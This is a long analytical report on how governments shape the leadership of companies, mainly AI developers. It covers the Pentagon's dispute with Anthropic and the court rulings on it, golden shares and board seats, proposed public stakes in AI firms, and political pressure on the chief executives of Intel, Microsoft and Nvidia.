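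The different wording explains much of the split. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252, because that section's "adversary" and "subvert" are narrower than section 4713's "any person" and "manipulate". The procedure differed too. Under section 4713, the Pentagon sent Anthropic its supporting documents on 19 March, considered a response and refused in June to reverse its decision. The majority decided this made any earlier failure to give notice harmless.

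The judges did disagree on free speech. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI. That is plausible for a ban limited to military work, the only ban the D.C. Circuit had to judge. Lin was also judging a government-wide ban and a boycott by private companies, and a dispute over one contract term can hardly explain either. But Michael's memo supported both designations, and its complaints about the press are hard to read as only about the contract.

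On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) argues that the full court will probably agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. In California, the government was expected to appeal against Lin's judgment, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*.

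For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it. Civilian agencies can buy Claude, and military contractors can use it in the rest of their business.

### A small contract and a much larger threat

The contract itself gave the Pentagon little influence. It was worth at most $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year. Anthropic was then on course for annual revenue of almost $20 billion, according to Bloomberg, so losing the whole contract would have cost it about 0.5% of its revenue.

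Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings threatened far more revenue than the loss of the contract. Anthropic told Lin's court that the full set of measures could cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even a loss of $2 billion would have been 20 times the contract's yearly value. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the measures. One partner switched to a competitor's model for its non-defence work with the Food and Drug Administration.

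These estimates are Anthropic's own, and it had a strong incentive to make them large. The government pointed out that the company's revenue kept growing in the spring, but Lin gave this little weight because her injunction was already protecting Anthropic by then. Some customers also realised early that the threat was weaker than it sounded. Microsoft concluded within a week that it could keep working with Anthropic outside defence.

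The government later admitted that it had no authority for the part of the pressure most likely to sway a board. That pressure lasted 27 days before Lin blocked it. Anthropic is rich and could hire good lawyers, but a start-up that sold mostly to defence contractors might have run out of money or lost its directors' loyalty before a judge ruled.

### Did anyone ask for Amodei to go?

Officials made the dispute personal from the start. In his post on 27 February, Hegseth accused both Anthropic and its chief executive, Amodei, of "duplicity". Trump wrote that the people running the company had "no idea what the real World is all about". In his memo, Michael cited Amodei's public statements as a reason for distrust.

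Amodei made matters worse with a memo to staff, which leaked on 4 March. In it he wrote that the administration disliked Anthropic partly because the company had not given Trump "dictator-style praise". He apologised for the tone the next day.

No public evidence shows that an official asked Anthropic to replace Amodei. The Pentagon's recorded demands were all about contract language, and Michael was still sending Amodei drafts on the day the formal notices arrived. An official who wanted Amodei removed would have had little reason to seek a deal with him.

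The government's later arguments come closer to a complaint about who leads Anthropic. In March Michael told the court that the company's "leadership" might alter Claude or shut it off. Government lawyers then argued that Anthropic could secretly change its models to reflect its moral views, whatever the contract said. If that was the real worry, signing the contract would not have resolved it, but new leaders might have. Both supply-chain laws require officials to consider less intrusive measures before they exclude a supplier, so a board that feared exclusion could propose replacing the chief executive as such a measure.

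Anthropic's board kept Amodei in his job through the designation and the June export order. The company's trustees had no money at stake, and dismissing him would have meant abandoning a position that Anthropic called essential to its purpose.

The dispute did affect which leaders worked with the Pentagon. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reached a deal within hours of Trump's order. A government with several capable suppliers can reward a leader who agrees with it without removing any other leader.

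### Orders under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make a company accept defence orders and fill them before its other work. On 24 February, Hegseth threatened to use the act against Anthropic but never did, so no court has decided whether it could force a developer to drop its usage restrictions.

Under Commerce Department rules, a company can ordinarily refuse an order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't accept its established terms of sale, unless Commerce directs otherwise. Anthropic could have argued that its two restrictions were established terms. The government could have replied that it already had the same model and only wanted different wording in the contract. The government's case would have been weaker if Claude itself refused the work, because Anthropic would then have had to train a new model, and the act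 is a doubtful basis for ordering a company to design a product it doesn't want to make.

Lin treated the threat as evidence of bad faith, because the government had called Anthropic essential to national security days before calling it a danger. Both claims could be true, since a military that depends on a supplier has more reason to worry about whether it is reliable. But it is hard to see why officials who feared sabotage by Anthropic would want to force it to keep supplying them.

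An order under the act would bind the company and leave its managers in place, but a leader who wilfully disobeyed it could face up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine. The original act also let the president requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953. A section of the 1948 draft law still lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses a compulsory military order. The managers would lose control of the plant for as long as the government ran it. The section was written for factories, and it is unclear whether it covers a company that supplies software.

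### The order on contractors' pay

On 7 January 2026, Trump tried to influence contractors' managers more directly, through their pay. His executive order, *Prioritizing the Warfighter in Defense Contracting*, told Hegseth to identify makers of critical weapons and equipment that were performing badly while buying back shares or paying dividends. A company that receives a notice has 15 days to submit an improvement plan approved by its board. If the plan is inadequate, the Pentagon can use its contract remedies or the Defense Production Act.

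The order also called for future contracts to tie executives' bonuses to results such as on-time delivery instead of short-term financial measures. The contracts would also let Hegseth freeze base salaries, except for inflation adjustments, at underperforming companies. Trump had said on social media that no defence executive should earn more than $5 million, but the order did not set that limit. An older law restricts only how much of an executive's pay a contractor can charge to the government.

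These terms would give the Pentagon a say in how a company rewards its managers, which the board normally decides, but they would not let it dismiss anyone. A formal notice of underperformance could still help directors who already wanted to replace the chief executive.

The order would probably have little effect on the leaders of AI developers. It targets companies that make weapons and equipment, so SpaceX, with its military satellites and launches, is more exposed than OpenAI or Anthropic. Founders such as Elon Musk and Amodei hold most of their wealth in shares, so freezing their salaries would hardly affect them. A hired manager who runs a developer's defence business and depends on an annual bonus would be affected much more.

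## When does a government get to appoint directors?

Governments have sometimes gained a seat on a company's board or a veto over the board's decisions. A government can do this by passing a statute, holding a golden share (a share whose special rights far exceed its monetary value), owning enough ordinary shares, or setting conditions when a company needs a rescue or permission to restructure. If a government only cancels a contract or withholds a licence, the board still decides what to do about the chief executive.

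| Route | Company | The government's right | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Comsat, 1962 | To appoint three of 15 directors | The president, with the Senate's consent |
| Golden share | US Steel, 2025 | To appoint one director and veto listed decisions | President Trump or his delegate |
| Golden share | BAE Systems, since the 1980s | To block changes to company rules on directors' nationality and foreign shareholdings | The UK business secretary |
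| Rescue | General Motors, March 2009 | To refuse new loans and call in old ones | The US Treasury |
| Ordinary shares | General Motors, July 2009 | To cast 60.8% of the votes for directors | The US Treasury |

### Comsat's presidential directors

The *Communications Satellite Act of 1962* created Comsat, a private company that would run America's part of a global satellite network. Telephone and telegraph companies elected six directors, other shareholders elected six, and the president appointed three to three-year terms. The whole board chose the company's officers and could dismiss them, so the president's appointees needed votes from at least five other directors to change the chief executive.

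The president had much more influence at the start. The act let him appoint the company's incorporators, who served as its first board. President Kennedy nominated them in October 1962, according to COMSAT's own history. They hired Joseph Charyk, then under secretary of the Air Force, as the company's first president, and he stayed in its leadership until the 1980s, long after the incorporators had left.

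The government's three seats on Comsat's board, which lapsed in March 2000, never made the company a public body, and the act expressly said it was not one. The right to appoint a majority would have changed that. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), the Supreme Court held that the passenger railway Amtrak was part of the government for First Amendment purposes, because Congress had created it for public ends and kept permanent authority to appoint most of its directors. If Congress set up a national AI company on those terms, the company probably could not turn away users for their political views.

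### Golden shares in US Steel and two British firms

Nippon Steel gave the US government a golden share in June 2025 to get its purchase of US Steel approved. Decisions that now need the president's consent include cutting promised investment, moving the headquarters and closing or idling plants (Spotlight PA, 2025). The June 2025 charter gave this power to Donald Trump by name while he was president and to the Commerce and Treasury departments afterwards, according to The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government ‘Golden Share’*. Anything the company did without a required consent would have no legal force.

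That November, in *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*, Trump (2025) named David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, to the government's board seat. In the same letter, he gave the veto to William Kimmitt, an under secretary of commerce. Both men keep these roles only while they work for the government, unless Trump decides otherwise.

The veto seems to have worked before the government had a director. In September 2025 US Steel told workers that it would stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, and then reversed the decision. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had called the chief executive, David Burritt, to say that Trump would use the golden share.

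The published list of vetoes doesn't include one over the choice of chief executive. But US Steel has disclosed that its security agreement with the government requires the chief executive and most of the directors to be American citizens.

Britain has used nationality rules like these for decades. The government kept £1 special shares in BAE Systems, which makes weapons and military aircraft, and Rolls-Royce, which makes aircraft engines and submarine reactors. These shares carry no votes at shareholder meetings. BAE's rules require a British chief executive and a British majority on the board, and cap any foreign shareholder at 15% of the votes. BAE cannot change these rules without the business secretary's consent. Rolls-Royce has a similar cap and its own rule on directors' nationality, and it needs consent to sell its nuclear business.

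BAE's board, not the business secretary, chooses the company's chief executive, from a pool narrowed by a citizenship rule. A similar rule at an American AI developer wouldn't affect Sam Altman, Dario Amodei or Elon Musk, who are all American citizens, but it could rule out some of their likely successors.

### How General Motors lost two chief executives in 2009

In December 2008 the US government lent General Motors (GM) $13.4 billion. The Treasury could demand the money back if the carmaker failed to show by the end of March that it could survive. GM then asked for up to $16.6 billion more. On 27 March Steven Rattner, who led President Obama's task force on the car industry, asked GM's chief executive, Rick Wagoner, to step aside. Wagoner resigned that weekend, and the chief operating officer, Fritz Henderson, took over.

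The government had no legal right to dismiss Wagoner, and GM's board had supported him. But GM would have run out of cash without another government loan, and nobody else would lend to it. If the board had refused to let him go, the company probably would not have survived.

By July the government also had an ordinary shareholder's power to elect directors. GM had gone through bankruptcy, and the Treasury held 60.8% of the new company in return for its money. The Treasury chose most of the new board, including the chairman, Ed Whitacre, a former head of AT&T. Officials promised to vote on only a few matters, such as electing directors and approving major deals, and to stay out of daily business.

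That December the new board pushed out Henderson too, and Whitacre replaced him. The administration said the directors had made this decision themselves, which is believable. It still shows how much an owner can affect by choosing the directors, since a board of Wagoner's old colleagues might well have kept Henderson, his deputy. The Treasury sold its last GM shares in December 2013.

No leading AI developer is in GM's position today, as Anthropic's record share sale showed. But developers spend so much on computing power that a market crash could leave one of them dependent on public money within months. The government could then force out that company's chief executive, as it did Wagoner.

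### Whom a government's director serves

A government-appointed director ordinarily owes the same duties as the other directors. The 1962 act set no separate duty for the directors whom the president appointed to Comsat's board. Delaware law governs US Steel and GM, and a Delaware judge held in *Phillips v. Insituform* (1987) that directors elected by a special class of shareholders owe that class no special loyalty. British directors must use independent judgement and promote the success of their company, so BAE's directors don't answer to the minister who holds the special share.

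This puts Shapiro in an awkward position, because the Commerce Department employs him and can end his time on the board by firing him. If Trump wanted a loss-making mill kept open, Shapiro would still have to consider what was good for US Steel. Kimmitt would have no such duty because he is not a director, and he could refuse consent simply because the closure would hurt the government's steel policy. A government that expects to disagree with a company is therefore better off with a veto than a board seat.

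### One vote in nine

Suppose Northlight, the fictional developer from earlier sections, gives its government one of nine board seats, or 11% of the board's votes. If the directors vote on whether to dismiss the chief executive, Mara Voss, the government's vote decides the outcome only when the other eight directors split four to four.

If each of the eight directors voted by coin toss, they would split evenly 27% of the time (in 70 of 256 combinations). Directors usually support the chief executive they hired, so the real figure is much lower. If each were 90% likely to back Voss, independently, they would split evenly in fewer than one vote in 200.

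The seat's main value is the information its holder receives. Board papers cover release plans, security failures, fundraising, and which executives might succeed Voss. An official who learns that four directors have lost confidence in Voss can tell when a delayed licence or an unfriendly phone call would have the most effect. Delaware courts have generally let a director who is a shareholder's acknowledged representative share board information with that shareholder, although a company can negotiate limits in advance. Northlight's other directors could also form a committee without the government's appointee and discuss Voss there.

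A veto over appointing chief executives would give the government more power than its one vote, because it could reject a candidate whom all nine directors supported. The government couldn't use that veto to remove Voss. The veto might even help her stay, since directors who are unsure whether officials will accept a successor have a reason to put up with her.

### Public stakes in AI developers

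On 5 June 2026 Trump told reporters that giving the public a share in AI companies could be "a beautiful thing", according to Axios' *Trump* (2026). NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants* reports that Altman had pitched the idea to him in early 2025. Officials were discussing a plan for companies to hand over shares voluntarily, with the returns going to the public, perhaps as a payment to every household.

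Trump's statement that he had talked to the companies about a partnership surprised some of them, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk*. By mid-June his advisers had not settled where the shares would go. Semafor reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted them to fund "Trump Accounts", the government's investment accounts for children, while Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund. Executives at Microsoft and Meta were unenthusiastic about the idea, and Trump's promised meeting with the industry's top executives had not taken place.

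In July the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had suggested giving the government 5% of the company. *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (Deutscher, 2026) valued the stake at $42.6 billion and noted that the plan might need an act of Congress. It was unclear whether officials would also want vetoes like those at US Steel. A source told Reuters reporters Freifeld and Alper that Anthropic and the administration had not discussed a stake.

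In an interview published on 1 October, Trump ruled out nationalising the leading developers but was still noncommittal about taking shares in them. Asked why the government didn't do so, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). No developer has publicly agreed to give the government shares.

A 5% stake would give the government almost no say over who leads these companies, because the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's trust and founders, and Musk would still choose the directors. Even the government's 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel came without a board seat.

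Owning shares could still change how officials behave. Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge told NOTUS that the government might hesitate to enforce safety rules if doing so would reduce the value of its investment. It might also hesitate to push to remove a chief executive whom investors liked.

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a far more drastic bill on 18 June. It would make AI companies with at least $200 million in annual AI sales pay a one-time tax of half their stock. According to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a seven-member commission would vote the shares and use them to block harmful decisions. The president would nominate the commissioners from a list from Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. The American Action Forum, a think tank that opposes the bill, notes that the commission would also name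 representatives to each company's board.

According to a summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, companies would have to hand over stock "in exact proportion" to what is outstanding and separate their AI work from their other businesses. If "in exact proportion" means half of every class of share, Musk's 85.1% of the votes would fall to about 43% in a separated xAI, and he could no longer choose its board alone. It is less clear how the tax would work at Anthropic, where the trust's power to elect directors comes from a single share that cannot sensibly be split. Roll Call (2026) judged the bill unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress.

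### What two attorneys general got from OpenAI

State officials have already changed how one developer chooses its directors. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2024 it planned to end the nonprofit's control of its business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the people a Delaware nonprofit is meant to benefit, which in OpenAI's case is "all of humanity". California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charitable assets in that state. OpenAI needed both attorneys general not to object, and it changed the plan.

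The final terms, from October 2025, are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). They leave the choice of the company's directors to the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, but most directors must be independent of management. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval before it sells itself or, with an exception for acquisitions, creates new shares that vote in director elections.

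Other terms require the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide a safety or security question. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk limits. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings and see everything its directors regularly see.

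Neither attorney general got a board seat, a veto over candidates or the power to dismiss anyone, but both did get regular information. Senior people from the company must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter. The Foundation must also give Bonta 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or gives up its sole right to appoint directors. The agreement doesn't let him forbid such a change himself, but three weeks is enough time to go to court. Not For Private Gain quotes Jennings as saying her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom".

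These terms would also complicate a federal golden share. If the federal government wanted a share in OpenAI with the right to elect a director, the Foundation would have to approve it, and Bonta would probably get three weeks' notice.

Critics doubt that the Foundation will use its powers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted one critic, Weissman, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because no one had seen it impose its values on the business. Kolter later testified that his committee had twice asked for a delay, which is some evidence against this view, but asking for a delay is a much smaller step than replacing a chief executive who sits on both boards.

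The attorneys general tried to reduce the overlap between the two boards by requiring that a second Foundation director, in addition to Kolter, be off the company's board within a year. Paul Christiano, who joined the Foundation in 2026, meets Delaware's version of the requirement. California's version refers to a "current" director, which, read strictly, means someone who was already on the Foundation's board in October 2025, so Christiano would not count.

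### Former officials whom the companies chose

Several developers have given senior posts to former government employees. OpenAI's board appointed Paul Nakasone as a director in June 2024, a few months after he left the National Security Agency, and put him on its safety committee. OpenAI said it wanted his knowledge of cybersecurity.

Dina Powell McCormick, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, joined Meta's board in April 2025 and left that December. In January 2026 Meta hired her as president and vice chairman, a senior executive position. Trump publicly praised the choice.

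Anthropic added Chris Liddell to its board in February 2026. Liddell was a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House. Before that, he was chief financial officer at Microsoft and then at GM. The Treasury was GM's largest shareholder when he worked there.

There is no public evidence that officials asked for any of these appointments. Trump put Shapiro on US Steel's board by letter and can remove him the same way, but he has no such power over Nakasone, Powell McCormick or Liddell. A company may well hire a former official in the hope of pleasing current ones, but the choice is its own, and it may get little in return. Two weeks after Liddell joined Anthropic's board, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk.

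## What can political pressure do without a legal order?

President Trump has no legal power to hire or fire executives at Intel, Microsoft or Nvidia, but between August 2025 and November 2026 he publicly told all three companies whom they should remove or take back. The results of this informal pressure varied widely.

| Company | What Trump asked for | What the company needed from the government | What happened |
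|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, August 2025 | The resignation of Lip-Bu Tan, the chief executive | Billions of dollars in promised grants | Tan stayed, and the government got 9.9% of the company |
| Microsoft, September 2025 | The dismissal of Lisa Monaco, president of global affairs | Federal contracts | Microsoft did not dismiss her that autumn |
| Nvidia, November 2026 | The return of Jensen Huang, who had just resigned as chief executive | Export licences, and an answer on whether Huang was a security risk | The board reinstated Huang |

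### Intel kept its chief executive and gave up shares

The chipmaker Intel was losing money in 2025. Tan, who became its chief executive that March, had spent decades investing in Chinese technology firms. He had also led Cadence, a chip-design software company that agreed in July 2025 to plead guilty to illegal sales to a Chinese military university.

On 6 August, Senator Tom Cotton wrote to Intel's board about CEO Tan's ties to China and raised the company's federal grants. The next day Trump posted that Tan was "highly CONFLICTED and must resign, immediately", according to Axios' *Trump demands Intel CEO resign, alleging conflicts over China ties*. Intel replied that its board and Tan were committed to American security interests, and gave no hint that he would leave. Its shares fell 3.1%, costing shareholders nearly $3 billion, on a day when other chip stocks rose.

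Tan met Trump at the White House on 11 August, and Trump praised him afterwards. On 22 August Intel announced that the government would take 9.9% of the company for $8.9 billion. The government was already due to pay Intel this money through CHIPS Act grants and a programme for secure military chips. Trump told reporters that Tan "walked in wanting to keep his job" and ended up giving the country $10 billion (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Trump says Intel agreed to give the government 10% of the chipmaker*).

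Trump may have exaggerated the connection. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted shares in return for the grants, so the government might have asked for them even if Trump had never mentioned Tan. But Tan had to negotiate while his own job was in doubt, which put him in a bad position to protect the company's shareholders.

The government got no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. So about two weeks after demanding Tan's resignation, Trump put nearly a tenth of the votes behind the directors who employed Tan.

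### Microsoft said nothing

Lisa Monaco, deputy attorney general under President Biden, joined Microsoft in 2025 to run its relations with foreign governments. On 26 September, Trump called her a menace to national security and posted that Microsoft should "immediately terminate" her employment, pointing to the company's large government contracts. He had already revoked her security clearance.

Microsoft declined to comment and kept Monaco on that autumn, and Trump announced no penalty. His reasons for letting the matter drop are unclear. Microsoft didn't need a grant, and federal agencies depend so heavily on its software that cancelling its contracts would have hurt them too. Microsoft's silence also gave Trump nothing to answer, and he had less to gain from a long fight over someone who wasn't the chief executive.

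### How Nvidia's board changed its mind

Nvidia designs most of the chips that developers use to train AI models. American officials investigated whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia's chips, had sent them to China illegally. Megaspeed denied it.

On 17 November Nvidia's chairman, Harvey Jones, told investors that the board did not intend to bring Huang back. Trump had said the day before that he "would not mind" Huang's return, and he grew more insistent through the week, according to Mollman's *Donald Trump’s Role in Jensen Huang’s Reinstatement Under Scrutiny*. That weekend Trump asked Vice President JD Vance to talk to Huang and lobby the board.

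Vance set out to get the directors an assurance that the administration did not consider Huang a national security threat and a statement that he was not facing criminal charges, according to *New York Times* reporting summarised by Stanciuc (2026) in *How Trump, Vance and a war room brought Jensen Huang back*. Trump said he first checked with the attorney general, Todd Blanche, and the intelligence chief, Jay Clayton, because he could not back Huang and then see him indicted. The *Wall Street Journal*, quoted in Political Wire's *The Frantic White House Push to Get Jensen Huang Back* (2026), described 48 hours in which Trump, Vance and others passed Blanche's assurances to directors. Semafor reported that Trump also phoned into a board meeting to argue for Huang.

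Nvidia announced on 23 November that its directors had voted unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang. The company said that input from "senior levels of the United States government" had made the board confident that Huang posed no security risk (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*).

Trump said he persuaded Nvidia's directors to bring back Jensen Huang. "I convinced them," he said in an interview cited in *Why Donald Trump believed he needed to get Jensen Huang back* (Madhani and Rugaber, 2026). He had a lot of help from a sharp fall in Nvidia's shares, from Elon Musk and other technology leaders who wanted Huang back, and from a petition signed by thousands of people. Trump admitted that the falling share price made the board much easier to persuade. When Huang returned, Nvidia's shares rose by about a third, and the S&P 500, an index of large American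 companies, rose 4.7% that day.

Investors gave the directors a strong motive to reverse their decision but could not tell them whether Huang was a security risk. If the directors had brought him back without asking the government, and prosecutors had then charged him, they would have looked reckless. The government's assurances were therefore probably necessary, but it is much less clear whether they would have been enough without the fall in the share price.

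### Critics, investigations and the Senate

Trump's critics had several complaints. Political Wire's *Trump Directed Effort to Reinstate Nvidia Chief* (2026) quotes the *New York Times* as saying he acted despite concerns within his own security agencies about the affair. He also held between $12.5 million and $58 million of Nvidia stock at the end of 2025, according to Madhani and Rugaber. The White House replied that outside managers run his portfolio using computer models, and that neither he nor his family can influence it.

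Trump argued that losing Huang's abilities would be "a far bigger threat" than the contacts with China. When CNBC asked about Alice Huang's reported contact with a Chinese intelligence officer, he answered that China speaks to everybody, including him (*Donald Trump Claims Credit for Jensen Huang Returning as Nvidia CEO*, 2026). That answer doesn't really address the concern, since a president's meetings with foreign leaders are public, while an executive's secret relationship could expose him to blackmail.

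A better defence is that Huang came back under closer supervision. Tatlow (2026), in *Jensen Huang is back for Nvidia*, points to a new board committee on national security and export controls and a new post of chief compliance officer. But the board set up the committee on 17 November, the day Jones ruled out Huang's return, so officials can hardly have demanded it as a condition of his return.

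Several investigations were still open when he returned. Nvidia was conducting its own. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices what listed companies tell investors, had opened a civil inquiry. According to the Associated Press article *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), the Justice Department was also investigating possible smuggling by Megaspeed.

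Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. He said that Trump had called him twice while he was out of the job, and that Vance had offered to make officials available to reassure the board (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). He denied giving Alice Huang sensitive information and said he did not believe she was a spy. He also conceded for the first time that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia's chips into China. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 (NPR, *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026), and Huang maintained that the company had obeyed the export rules.

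Senators from both parties were unconvinced. Pete Ricketts, a Republican, wanted to subpoena Nvidia's directors about Huang's departure and return. The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, demanded that Nvidia preserve its records (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The committee also authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he did not agree to appear on 17 December. Nvidia said the testimony had shown its commitment to national security. A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company.

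Trump's assurances could not protect Huang or the directors from Congress. A board that gives in to the president may anger another part of the government instead.

### Assurances that directors cannot check

Nvidia's directors could question Huang and search the company's records, but they could not see what American intelligence agencies knew about Alice Huang or what was in a prosecutor's file. Without that information they could hardly decide whether to reinstate him, so they had to ask the government. Trump told CNBC that the directors "did ask for assurance on the national security threat", and that officials gave it based on everything they knew.

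Access to classified files gives officials influence that a private investor or a newspaper doesn't have. If officials say a leader is safe, the board loses its best reason for keeping the leader out, and the directors gain a defence if shareholders later sue. If officials decline to comment, the directors have to allow for the possibility of a serious security problem. An official could therefore end a candidate's chances without making an accusation that the candidate could rebut. Having a director with a security clearance would help only a little, because officials would still decide whether to show that director the file, and the director could not discuss it with colleagues who lacked clearances.

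Nvidia did not name the officials who advised its board or describe their evidence. The reported concerns within the security agencies don't prove that the assurance was false, because an agency could believe both that Alice Huang worked for Chinese intelligence and that Jensen Huang had revealed no secrets. But the officials worked for a president who had already announced the answer he wanted, and the directors had no independent way to check what they were told.

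### Trump's story about an executive and jail

In a CBS *60 Minutes* interview on 8 November 2026, Trump said that someone at one of the big AI companies had been "doing something bad with AI". According to *Trump Says He Secretly Threatened to Arrest the Head* (Wilkins, 2026), he said that "we" called this person and told them to kiss their family good night because they were going to jail in the morning.

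Trump said the warning changed the executive's behaviour. EconoTimes' *Trump Says Jail Warning Changed Unnamed AI Company Leader's Behavior* (2026) describes his account as unverified, so the public cannot tell whether the call took place. He did not name the executive, the company or the caller, and IBTimes UK's *Trump Recounts Asking an AI Executive if He Liked Orange* (2026) notes that he gave no details of the conduct or of any investigation.

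Even if Trump made up the call, his story could influence other executives. Those who hear him describe it on television have some reason to fear getting a similar call.

### Why a board might give way

A board that receives a political demand has to guess how likely punishment is and how much it would cost. The directors of Northlight, the fictional developer, might see a one in four chance that the defence ministry will drop its $120 million contract if the chief executive, Mara Voss, stays. The expected loss is then $30 million a year, and they should keep Voss if she is worth more than that to the company. They might also look for something cheaper to offer the minister, as Intel arguably did with its shares.

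Officials can raise the directors' estimate very cheaply. After one company suffers, every other board will put the odds higher.

Investors judge political threats for themselves and react before the government acts. Intel's shareholders lost money within hours of Trump's post, before any official had taken action on a grant. A falling share price also prompts calls from large investors, who may not care whether the demand was fair.

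Access to officials matters too. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, advised the White House on AI and donated to Trump's ballroom project. In 2025 Nvidia reached a deal that let it sell some chips to China in return for giving the US government 15% of the revenue. Directors can reasonably think that a chief executive's relationship with the president helps or harms the company, however well that person runs it.

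When a board faces political pressure to remove a blameless executive, the directors' duty to the company can support either choice. They could dismiss the executive to protect the company's contracts, or keep the executive because giving way would invite further demands. Shareholders would struggle to win a lawsuit over either decision, because Delaware courts rarely overturn a decision that informed directors made in good faith and without a conflict of interest.

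### When persuasion becomes coercion

Officials may criticise a company and urge it to change its leaders, but they may not threaten punishment to make it suppress speech they dislike. The Supreme Court made this distinction in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). Rhode Island had set up a commission to protect young people from indecent books. The commission wrote to a wholesaler, listing the titles it objected to and reminding him that it could recommend prosecutions. A police officer then visited to ask what he had done about the books, and the wholesaler stopped selling them.

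Rhode Island argued that the commission, which had no power to ban anything, had only given advice. The Court ruled that the notices were a form of censorship, because people do not lightly ignore a public officer's thinly veiled threat to prosecute them.

The Court applied the same principle unanimously in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). The association alleged that Maria Vullo, who regulated insurers in New York, had privately told executives at Lloyd's, the insurance market, that she would go easy on unrelated violations if they stopped doing business with gun groups. The Court held that this would be unconstitutional if true. It considered what Vullo said and how, what power she had over Lloyd's, whether Lloyd's took her words as a threat, and whether she mentioned bad consequences. The official's power matters a great deal because the same words are more frightening from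 a regulator than from a mayor with no authority over the company.

These cases concern speech, so they can give a company's leader only limited help. Trump objected to Tan's business ties, so Tan would have had a weak claim under the First Amendment. If Microsoft had dismissed Monaco, she would have had a stronger claim than Tan, because Trump complained largely about her work for his political opponents and mentioned the company's contracts. The publicly known pressure at Nvidia was mostly argument and reassurance, which the Constitution allows.

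The jail threat, if it happened, would be harder to classify. Prosecutors are allowed to warn a suspect of coming charges for a real crime. But threatening jail to silence an executive, or to punish lawful criticism, would be very close to what Rhode Island did.

### Why companies seldom sue

A company that gives in usually prefers peace with the government to suing it. In *Bantam Books*, the wholesaler received the threats, but the publishers sued. In *Vullo*, Lloyd's received them, and the gun group sued.

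An executive dismissed under pressure would have more reason to sue but would find it hard to prove that the pressure caused the dismissal. The board could say it had lost confidence for its own reasons, and that might be partly true. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court held that social media users who blamed officials for the removal of their posts lacked standing to sue, because they had not shown that official pressure, rather than the platforms' own judgement, was likely to harm them in future.

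Judges can sometimes treat a company's decision as the government's. In *United States v. Stein* (2008), a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of charges against 13 former partners and employees of the accounting firm KPMG, because prosecutors had pressed the firm to stop paying the defendants' legal fees. Government pressure may be harder to prove when a president phones a board, because the call may leave no evidence, whereas the prosecutors in *Stein* left plenty.

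Winning a lawsuit may also bring little compensation. Courts cannot make a president pay damages for official acts, and other officials are often immune unless earlier cases clearly showed that their conduct was illegal. In 2025 an appeals court found that Vullo had this immunity, even though the Supreme Court had ruled against her on the principle.

The law firms that Trump targeted in 2025 faced the same choice as these companies. Four of them, including Perkins Coie, sued over his orders and won in the trial courts. Nine others made deals and promised free legal work worth nearly $1 billion in total. Those nine had better access to lawyers than almost any company, so their choice suggests that legal costs are not the main obstacle. They were more afraid of losing clients while they waited for a ruling.

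When officials protect a leader, there may be nobody with a good reason to sue. Colette Kress, who ran Nvidia while Huang was away, returned to her job as finance chief, and shareholders had just seen their shares jump in value.

### What would be different at an AI developer

Intel and Nvidia do not build frontier models. Microsoft builds some but is better known in AI as OpenAI's partner and investor. The three companies' boards were also easier to influence than those of some developers. Huang owned less than 4% of Nvidia, so unlike Musk at SpaceX, he could not outvote directors who wanted to remove him or choose new ones who would reinstate him.

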